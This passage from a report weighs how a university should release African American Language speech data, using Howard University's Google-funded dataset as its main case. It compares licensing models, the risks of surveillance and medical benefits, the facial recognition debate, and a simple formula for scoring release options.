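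Payments to participants came to roughly $320,000 at most, or 0.3% of the value of LEO Technologies' contract with the federal prisons. Staff, events and transcription would have added to the cost, but a surveillance company could still afford a similar collection. It might find recruiting people much harder. Lucretia Williams, who led the project at Howard, said the events helped show participants that the researchers weren't just taking their data. The team also sent participants newsletters after it finished the dataset, according to Flannery in *AI and HU*.

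### Who can use it

Google's funding came with a licence to use the data commercially, including to improve its own products. Everyone else needs Howard University's permission. Howard said in April that the dataset would be "publicly available this month", but when it released the data in June 2025, only researchers and institutions at historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) could get access. Washingtonian reports that they have to apply with a specific project.

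Howard said it would consider a wider release later. According to AURN News' *Can This Howard and Google Project Make AI Less Biased?*, Howard would prioritise organisations whose work supports "inclusivity, empowerment and community-driven research".

After the release, Washington told Howard's student newspaper, The Hilltop, that only Google was using the dataset. Howard was discussing rules for its use with other large companies and hoped that selling licences would raise money and add safeguards, according to the article, *Howard And Google Partner To Improve Speech Recognition for Black Users*. The team was also setting up a consortium to collect more speech, including from states with smaller Black populations such as Arizona.

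Hill (2026), in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices*, described the effort in October as still under way. Neither Howard nor Google appears to have published an error rate for software trained on the data, so it's unclear how much the project has helped AAL speakers.

The restriction disadvantages AAL speakers who use other companies' products. In the 2020 test of five companies' systems, the gap between Black and white speakers was 22 percentage points for Apple, 15 for Amazon and 12 for Google, now the only company using the data. For iPhone owners to get a similar benefit, Apple would have to license Howard's recordings or collect its own.

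### Whether the terms bar policing

Howard's public statements about the dataset cover who can have the data and what values the work should reflect, but they don't mention policing or surveillance. Williams has spoken of creating and enforcing "Dataset Fair Use Guidelines", and Howard University's *A Tool for All* says the researchers wrote guidelines for any institution that uses the recordings. Those guidelines may well forbid surveillance, but the university hasn't described them in enough detail for outsiders to tell. On the public evidence, Howard's main safeguard is its power to refuse access.

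That power should protect the participants fairly well. An hour of someone's speech is enough to identify or imitate their voice, and LEO Technologies now lets investigators search prison calls for a voice sample. Howard keeps the dataset on campus servers and knows who has asked for it, so a leak is less likely than with a public download. Its researchers are also using the recordings to study how to tell real voices from fake ones.

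Refusing access does much less to protect AAL speakers in general, because Google can already use the data to improve the speech recognition it sells through its cloud service. As with Amazon's service, both hospitals and prisons could use an improved version. Nothing in the public announcements requires Google to withhold it from police or prisons, though there is no evidence that police have benefited from the project.

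Williams has her own doubts about the arrangement. She wrote that when powerful institutions hold Black people's data, it "historically has never ended well", but also that leaving Black people out of the data would widen the digital divide. Heldreth has said that Black people, rather than a conglomerate or Google, should own the data. Howard's ownership gives it real bargaining power over future users, but less over Google, which already has a licence.

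### How other projects control their data

Howard's arrangement is unusual. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed 44 papers and found a "critical gap" in work on giving communities a say in governing speech recognition. Of those papers, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, and only two from linguistics.

Five other ways of releasing language data or models are useful comparisons:

- CORAAL's compilers removed personal information such as addresses, according to *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024), and released the interviews under a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use.
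- TwitterAAE consists of public tweets, whose authors didn't sign up to help train software.
- Responsible-AI licences let anyone use a model or dataset, except for a list of banned purposes. A well-known example is the licence for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022.
- The Kaitiakitanga licence comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected recordings of the Māori language. The name refers to guardianship.
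- MIMIC is a collection of hospital records with patients' names removed. Researchers have to prove who they are and complete training before they can see it.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What is forbidden | What can be checked | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard dataset | Howard, for everyone except Google | No banned uses announced | Who has the data | No penalty announced; Howard could refuse further access |
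| CORAAL | Nobody approves users | Commercial use | Mainly published work | The licence ends, and the owner can sue |
| TwitterAAE | Nobody approves users | Surveillance, under Twitter's rules for developers | Very little once someone has a copy | Twitter can cut off a developer's access to tweets |
| BLOOM's licence | Nobody approves users | Listed uses, including some in law enforcement | Very little after download | The owner can restrict use or sue |
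| Kaitiakitanga licence | Te Hiku Media | Uses that go against Māori values or the speakers' consent | Who has the data | Te Hiku can refuse to work with the user again |
| MIMIC | The data's custodians | Identifying patients or sharing the records | Identity and training, before access | Loss of access |

A ban on commercial use is a poor way to prevent surveillance. CORAAL's licence would stop a company from using the recordings to build an AI scribe that it sells to hospitals. But a police department isn't a business, so its own analysts could probably use the recordings.

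Access can also depend more on whether a company pays than on how it will use the data. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a major distributor of speech and text collections, doesn't let non-members use its data in commercial products. A company that joins can get a commercial licence for almost all of its databases, according to its *LDC September 2026 Newsletter* (2026), although some collections have their own limits. A general rule like this would treat a prison phone company and a maker of hospital software the same way.

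BLOOM's licence includes a list of banned uses. It forbids using the model to produce information for law enforcement, such as a prediction from someone's writing that they will commit a crime. It also forbids giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. A scribe that only wrote down what a patient said would probably be allowed, but one that also explained a blood test would not. A licence for AAL data would need to change this list, or it would block some of the medical uses that justify releasing the data.

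The Kaitiakitanga licence also requires users to pass benefits back to Māori people. Howard's participants received a single round of payments, and the university now hopes to raise money from licences. It hasn't said whether participants would receive any of that money.

Medical data agreements can be stricter about what happens after a project ends. PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement* covers recordings linked to information about the speakers' health. Recipients have to destroy the data when it's no longer useful for their research, when the agreement ends, or as soon as the provider asks, whichever comes first. They can keep copies only for legal requirements, audits or the integrity of a study. A similar clause would be useful in an AAL agreement because it would let the provider act before a breach turns into a lawsuit. But PhysioNet's clause mentions only the data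 and copies of it, so a recipient could delete all the recordings and still keep a model trained on them.

### Datasets that stayed in use

Withdrawing a dataset often doesn't stop people from using it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Two of these, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, had been withdrawn by their creators in 2019 after public criticism. DukeMTMC used footage from surveillance cameras on a university campus, and MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces.

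Both datasets stayed in circulation after their withdrawal. Other researchers had made copies and derivative datasets that were still online, and new papers continued to use them. Some researchers may not have known about the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues also found that some developers had trained models on data licensed only for non-commercial use, then released the models under licences that allowed commercial use.

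Howard's recordings are probably less likely to spread this way. Anyone could download DukeMTMC, whereas Howard approves each applicant and could check on a few dozen recipients by email. But its plans for a consortium and more company licences would increase the number of copies, and one approved researcher could still pass the data to someone else. The risk would also grow if recipients published parts of the recordings or new datasets based on them.

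Restrictions can also get lost by accident. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models. Popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of the licences and had an error rate above 50%. A developer who wanted to obey a dataset's terms could therefore be misled about them.

These were mostly public text collections, so the figures don't predict what would happen to private recordings. A Howard applicant deals directly with the university and should know the rules, but someone who later downloads a model from that applicant may not know the rules existed.

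### Whether a court would enforce the limits

Licence terms can be hard to enforce even against someone who knowingly breaks them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that many restrictions on AI models may be unenforceable. A licence usually gives permission to do what copyright would otherwise forbid, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects most model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If it doesn't, a user may not need the permission, and the owner can't use copyright law to enforce the conditions attached to it.

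The owner could instead claim that the user broke a contract. Henderson and Lemley think this may also fail, because federal copyright law can override state contract claims that would create similar rights. They also point out that people regularly violated AI companies' terms, and that model developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order. Courts have therefore had little chance to settle the question.

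Howard can probably enforce limits on its recordings more easily than a developer can enforce limits on a model. Copyright can protect sound recordings, and the university can require recipients to sign an agreement before receiving them. But a contract generally binds only those who agree to it. If an HBCU researcher published a speech recogniser trained on the recordings and a police department downloaded it, Howard might have a claim against the researcher but not against the police.

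Howard would also have trouble proving what it had lost. If better software led police to search more phone calls, the callers would be harmed, but they wouldn't be parties to the licence. The agreement could name a fixed payment for each breach or give someone else the right to enforce it, though a court might not uphold either term. The 2023 MOU has the same weakness.

Some limits on surveillance have worked because the data's owner could turn off access. In 2016, the ACLU in California revealed that a company called Geofeedia was using data from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram to help police monitor protesters. The platforms cut off its access without waiting for a court. This worked because Geofeedia needed a constant supply of new posts, whereas a recipient with a complete copy of the speech dataset doesn't need anything more from Howard. The university could keep some power to cut off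 access by letting outsiders run experiments on its servers without downloading the recordings.

Regulators can sometimes force a company to delete a model as well as its data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The agency had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The remedy depended on the company deceiving consumers, which a company that broke Howard's licence wouldn't necessarily have done.

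### What a trained model carries away

Suppose a developer trains a speech recogniser on Howard's recordings. For each recording, the software produces a transcript, compares it with the correct one, and adjusts its weights to make similar errors less likely. After many recordings, it gets better at transcribing AAL speakers who aren't in the recordings. The improvement is stored in the weights, so deleting the recordings doesn't undo it.

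The effect can then spread to software that was never trained on the original recordings. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), researchers used a small amount of AAL speech from CORAAL and YouTube to train a classifier that detects AAL in audio. They used the classifier to select more AAL speech, then further trained a speech recogniser on that selection.

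The recogniser's word error rate on AAL fell by 7.7%, and the gap between its error rates on AAL and mainstream English fell by 38.9%. Both figures are relative, so a word error rate of 20% would have fallen to about 18.5%. This modest gain came from data that the classifier identified, and CORAAL only helped train the classifier. A rule that covered only copies of CORAAL therefore wouldn't apply to the finished recogniser.

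The tweet-based classifier spread in the same way. Deas, Vente and colleagues could run it on web pages without obtaining the tweets again, and the people who wrote the tweets had no practical way to object.

To keep improvements from reaching police and prisons, a licence would have to cover trained models, the services that use them, and any new training data selected or transcribed with those models. Google might refuse such terms, because it would have to keep a separate recogniser for police and prisons or turn them away as customers. Howard has the best chance of getting these terms before it hands over its next set of recordings, while Google still needs something from the university.

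Checking those terms would be difficult, because a recogniser's accuracy on AAL wouldn't alone show whether it had learned from Howard's recordings, another company's phone calls, or both. Howard could require companies to record every model they train on its data and every service that uses one, and have an outside auditor inspect the records. The auditor could use them to catch a company that sold a service to a customer the terms exclude, but would find it much harder to catch one that left a model out of its records.

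## How to weigh a dataset's release

Anyone who holds AAL data has to decide whether to release it before knowing who will use it. A similar dispute over facial recognition began almost a decade ago, and there is now some evidence of how it turned out.

### When software failed on Black faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, according to Digital Government Hub's summary of the study, also titled *Gender Shades* (2018). Microsoft responded by balancing its training data, which quickly made its software much better at classifying Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

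People who wanted companies to include more Black faces in their facial recognition data argued that products should work for everyone, and that better recognition would mean fewer wrongful arrests. In trials by London's Metropolitan Police, 98.1% of the software's matches were wrong.

Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, had already argued against making the technology better at recognising Black people. Hassein, a programmer, had heard Joy Buolamwini describe having to wear a white mask before facial recognition software would detect her. He sympathised, but as someone who wants to abolish police and prisons, he saw "no reason to support" technology that helps the state recognise Black people. Baltimore police had used facial recognition to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death. He suggested demanding that police stop using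 the technology.

Zoé Samudzi responded to the point about wrongful arrests in *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way* (The Daily Beast, 2019). She doubted that better software would make police more careful about whom they arrest, because they already arrest Black people for "fitting the description". As a precedent, she cited South Africa's apartheid government, which used a Polaroid camera with a 42% stronger flash to photograph Black people for the passbooks that controlled their movements. The camera was more useful for controlling Black people because it took better pictures of dark skin.

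Part of the case for refusal depends on which mistakes the face recognition software makes. A miss, where it fails to match two photos of the same person, can benefit someone the police are looking for, as *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out. The document is from NIST, the US government's standards agency, which tests these systems. A false match, where the software matches photos of two different people, can get an innocent person arrested.

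In face recognition, the racial gap is small for misses and much larger for false matches. Among ten of the best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe. That figure is uncertain, since country of birth is a rough proxy for race and the chief scientist of one leading company puts the racial gap in practice at about 1.5 times. Hassein was responding to software that didn't notice Black faces, which might hide someone from a camera, but the systems police use to match photos are more likely to make an innocent Black person a suspect.

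This weakens the idea that bad software protects people, but it doesn't address Samudzi's other objection, about what police do with a correct match.

### How the dispute turned out

Between 2020 and 2025, face recognition software's error rate for finding a person in a large collection of mugshots fell by a factor of five. The racial gap narrowed at some companies, but at others Black people's share of the remaining errors didn't fall. Companies don't seem to have to choose between accuracy and fairness, because NIST found in 2019 that the most equitable systems were also among the most accurate.

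Police kept using facial recognition even after some large companies withdrew. In June 2020, IBM said it would stop its research on the technology, and Amazon and Microsoft also distanced themselves from police use, according to Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020). But police could still buy it from other companies, such as Clearview. About 10% of US police departments now use facial recognition, and New York's department made 2,878 arrests with its help in the first five years of use.

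The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the US by March 2026, mostly of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the total at over a dozen by June. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face and police steered the victim towards identifying him. Better software might have spared Gatlin, but a rule against searching with such a poor photo would have too.

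Some places have adopted rules like that. San Francisco and Boston banned police use of face recognition, Montana and Utah require a warrant, and Detroit requires other evidence before police put a matched suspect in a line-up. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that a match alone can't justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). So Hassein got his ban in a few cities while companies kept improving the software. The two campaigns were more compatible than they looked in 2017, although most police departments still face no ban.

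Collecting the data can also be exploitative. The AI Now Institute describes a project that offered Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta $5 Starbucks gift cards for scans of their faces. The institute calls programmes that claim to include people but do them more harm than good "predatory inclusion". AAL data doesn't have to be collected on such terms. Howard University, for example, paid its participants up to $599 and kept ownership of the recordings.

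### Where the comparison breaks down

The case for refusal is in one way stronger for speech than for faces, because bad transcription may hide some AAL speakers, whereas bad face matching mostly didn't hide Black people. If a recogniser garbles much of what a caller says, a keyword search will probably miss the call. But bad transcription can also make an innocent remark look suspicious, as in the jail call about the TV.

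The benefits of AAL comprehension are also harder to replace. Someone whose phone doesn't recognise their face can type a passcode, but a patient whose nurse's software misunderstands them may never find out. (Facial recognition has some serious benefits too. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children.)

Finally, a city can ban facial recognition because it's a distinct product. But comprehension of AAL comes as part of general transcription services and language models, which the city might also use to caption its council meetings. A law would have to restrict a specific use, such as transcribing every call from a jail. Such a law would be harder to write, but it would protect all callers, including those who speak WME.

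### What AAL speakers say they want

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans when a language model should write in AAL. For each of several situations, participants could choose always WME, always AAL, automatic adjustment to the user, a setting the user controls, or no preference. They tended to prefer WME in formal settings such as email, and wanted to choose when to switch to AAL. Automatic adjustment was more popular for text messages.

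The participants joined through an online research site. Their average age was 34, and 81 of them had attended at least some college. They had to be familiar with AAL but didn't have to speak it.

In the study, 228 Black Americans also rated text on a scale from −2 to 2. They gave GPT-4o mini's imitations of interview speech 1.18 for containing AAL features, compared with 0.18 for the real speech. On average, they didn't find the imitations mocking or offensive, except for Llama 3's imitation tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for real tweets.

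For *Finding A Voice* (2025), Finch, Paek and colleagues recruited university students who grew up with AAL and used it often. Twelve of them rated written chatbots and eight rated spoken ones. In writing, the chatbot that used standard English scored best on every measure, and the ones with the heaviest AAL scored worst. In speech, the students preferred an African American voice but liked it best when the words were in standard English. They were judging other people's conversations, so they might have reacted differently to a chatbot talking to them.

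Both studies are about imitation. A person who wants replies in WME may still want to be understood when they write in AAL, just as a patient may want a doctor to understand them without copying how they talk. The evidence that people want to be understood comes mainly from research on what happens when they aren't. Sandoval and colleagues cite interviews in which AAL speakers said they changed how they talk so that software would understand them, and felt frustrated and alienated as a result. The older Black adults who asked Google Home about their health had the same trouble.

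Surveillance doesn't seem to have come up in these studies. Sandoval's situations covered work, customer service, messages and education, and Finch's ratings covered qualities such as warmth, trust and clarity. The results therefore don't show whether people who want software to understand them would still want that if jails got the same software.

Capital B, a news organisation that covers Black communities, interviewed several Black technologists who worried about surveillance. Avriel Epps, a computational social scientist, said that training data needs to represent Black people. But she also said technology can make violence against Black communities more efficient, so criticising the system it supports comes before questions about the technology. These are the views of a few experts and activists, and AAL speakers in general may disagree.

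A better survey would put the trade-off to people directly. It could ask whether they would want clinics to have better software if prisons got it too, and how many extra monitored calls they would accept in exchange for more accurate medical notes. The sample should include people with relatives in prison and people with chronic pain, because both groups have a lot at stake and may well answer differently.

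### Guidance for researchers

*The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) warned that tools built on some groups' language can exclude everyone else, and that tools built for good purposes can also be used for bad ones. AAL data raises both problems. The paper helped get researchers to discuss these harms, but it doesn't say what to do when fixing the first problem makes the second worse.

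In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) asked who should decide which uses are acceptable. Their main example was a published system that predicted prison sentences from the facts of a case. The 2023 MOU leaves the same question open.

For *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee and colleagues (2023) surveyed language researchers and found that most worried about misuse of their work but did little about it. They proposed a checklist that conferences could add to their ethics reviews. Their definition of dual use centres on malicious reuse, which fits AAL data badly because a sheriff who buys call monitoring under a lawful contract isn't acting maliciously and may be trying to prevent a suicide.

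Newer guidance on releasing AI models is more useful here. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. The same reasoning applies to benefits. If clinics could fix most errors in their notes with better microphones, a new dataset would do less good than the size of the problem suggests.

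### A way to compare the options

One way to apply this is to estimate the effect of each release option on each kind of user, then add up the results:

$$V = \sum_u p_u \, m_u \, n_u \, s_u$$

For each kind of user $u$:

- $p_u$ is the chance that they get the data, or a model trained on it
- $m_u$ is the marginal contribution, here the share of their current errors on AAL that the data would remove
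- $n_u$ is the number of AAL speakers whose words they process in a year
- $s_u$ is the average effect on one of those speakers if the errors disappeared completely, positive if it helps them and negative if it harms them

Only $p$ depends on how the holder releases the data. The formula assumes that removing twice as many errors has twice the effect, which is probably wrong but good enough for a first estimate.

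Suppose a university has recorded AAL speakers describing their health and must choose between open release, release under a signed agreement, and no release. The numbers in this example are invented. One point is the benefit to an average patient of a year without AAL errors in their medical notes, and the harm to a person under surveillance is three points.

| User | Errors removed | AAL speakers a year | Effect per speaker | Total if they get the data |
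|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI scribes | 10% | 1,000,000 | +1 | +100,000 |
| Prison phone companies | 1% | 2,000,000 | −3 | −60,000 |
| Makers of police software | 10% | 200,000 | −3 | −60,000 |

The prison phone companies gain little from the data because they have their own recordings. They still account for as much harm as the makers of police software because they process ten times as many people's words, so a small marginal contribution doesn't by itself mean little harm.

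The next table gives the chance that each kind of user gets the data. Under a signed agreement, half of the scribe makers don't get it because they don't apply or can't accept the terms. The chances for prisons and police aren't zero, because people who didn't sign can still benefit from the data by using models trained on it.

| Option | Scribe makers | Prison phone companies | Police software makers | Total |
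|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 90% | 90% | 90% | −18,000 |
| Signed agreement | 50% | 10% | 20% | +32,000 |
| No release | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The signed agreement scores 0.5 × 100,000 − 0.1 × 60,000 − 0.2 × 60,000 = 32,000. "No release" scores zero because the formula measures change. Patients would still have errors in their notes, and police would still monitor people with the software they already have.

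On these numbers, the agreement is the best option as long as the risk of a leak is low enough. If prisons and police had the same chance $q$ of getting the data, the total would be 50,000 − 120,000$q$, which reaches zero when $q$ is about 42%. Above that, the university should keep the data to itself.

An agreement could easily pass that point by accident. For example, the university might sign with one large speech company, which uses the recordings to improve a service it sells to hospitals, prisons and police. All three might then have a 90% chance of benefiting, and the agreement would be no safer than putting the data online.

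### Changing the least certain number

The harm to a person under surveillance is the hardest number to estimate. It has to account for both the people whom better comprehension clears of false suspicion and the people whose private remarks it exposes. The table varies only that number.

| Harm per person under surveillance | Open release | Signed agreement | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90,000 | 50,000 | Open release |
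| 1 | 54,000 | 44,000 | Open release |
| 3 | −18,000 | 32,000 | Signed agreement |
| 10 | −270,000 | −10,000 | No release |

Open release is best when the harm is below about 1.3 points, release under the agreement is best between about 1.3 and 8.3, and no release is best above that. If better comprehension mostly prevented false accusations, the harm would be negative and the case for open release would be even stronger.

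The agreement is also the safer choice if it's unclear whether the harm is one point or three. If both are equally likely, the agreement scores 38,000 on average, compared with 18,000 for open release.

The medical benefit is also uncertain, because it isn't yet clear that more accurate notes lead to better treatment of pain. If the true benefit were half as large, the harm would be six times the benefit instead of three times. The agreement would still be better than no release, but only by 7,000, and it would be worse if the true benefit were less than 36% of the original figure. The data might also remove less than 10% of scribes' errors. With the harm at three points, the agreement breaks even at 3.6%. If the data removed only 1%, the university should keep it private.

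A university can improve the balance of benefit and risk through its choice of what to record. In the Chicago project, general AAL tweets did not improve a system that monitored one particular group. Recordings of people describing their symptoms would probably help a clinical scribe more than a police analyst, while recordings of young people chatting about their neighbourhood might help the analyst more.

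### What the sum leaves out

People in the recordings can consent to their release, but they can't consent for others it affects, such as a prisoner's mother whose calls become easier to search. The nearest substitute is to give AAL speakers from the affected groups a say in the decision, including how heavily to weigh the harm. If researchers set that weight alone, they are deciding for other people how bad it is to be surveilled.

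A total of 32,000 doesn't show whether patients gain while prisoners' families lose, or whether the same people bear both the gains and the losses. Someone who thinks harm to people in jail should count double, because they can't choose another phone company, can raise the harm from prison monitoring from three points to six. The agreement then scores 26,000 and open release scores −72,000.

The university can share the data under an agreement first and release it openly later, but it can't take back an open release. So when two options score about the same, it should choose the one it can change. It could also start with a few recipients and check what they do with the data before approving more.

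The formula also allows enough benefit to outweigh any harm, but some harms can't be justified this way. No number of better medical notes would justify jailing Gatlin for 17 months, or letting investigators read a transcript of a prisoner's call to a lawyer. Before applying the formula, the university should rule out any option that it expects to lead to such violations. If participants agreed only to medical research, it should also rule out any option that gives the recordings to police.
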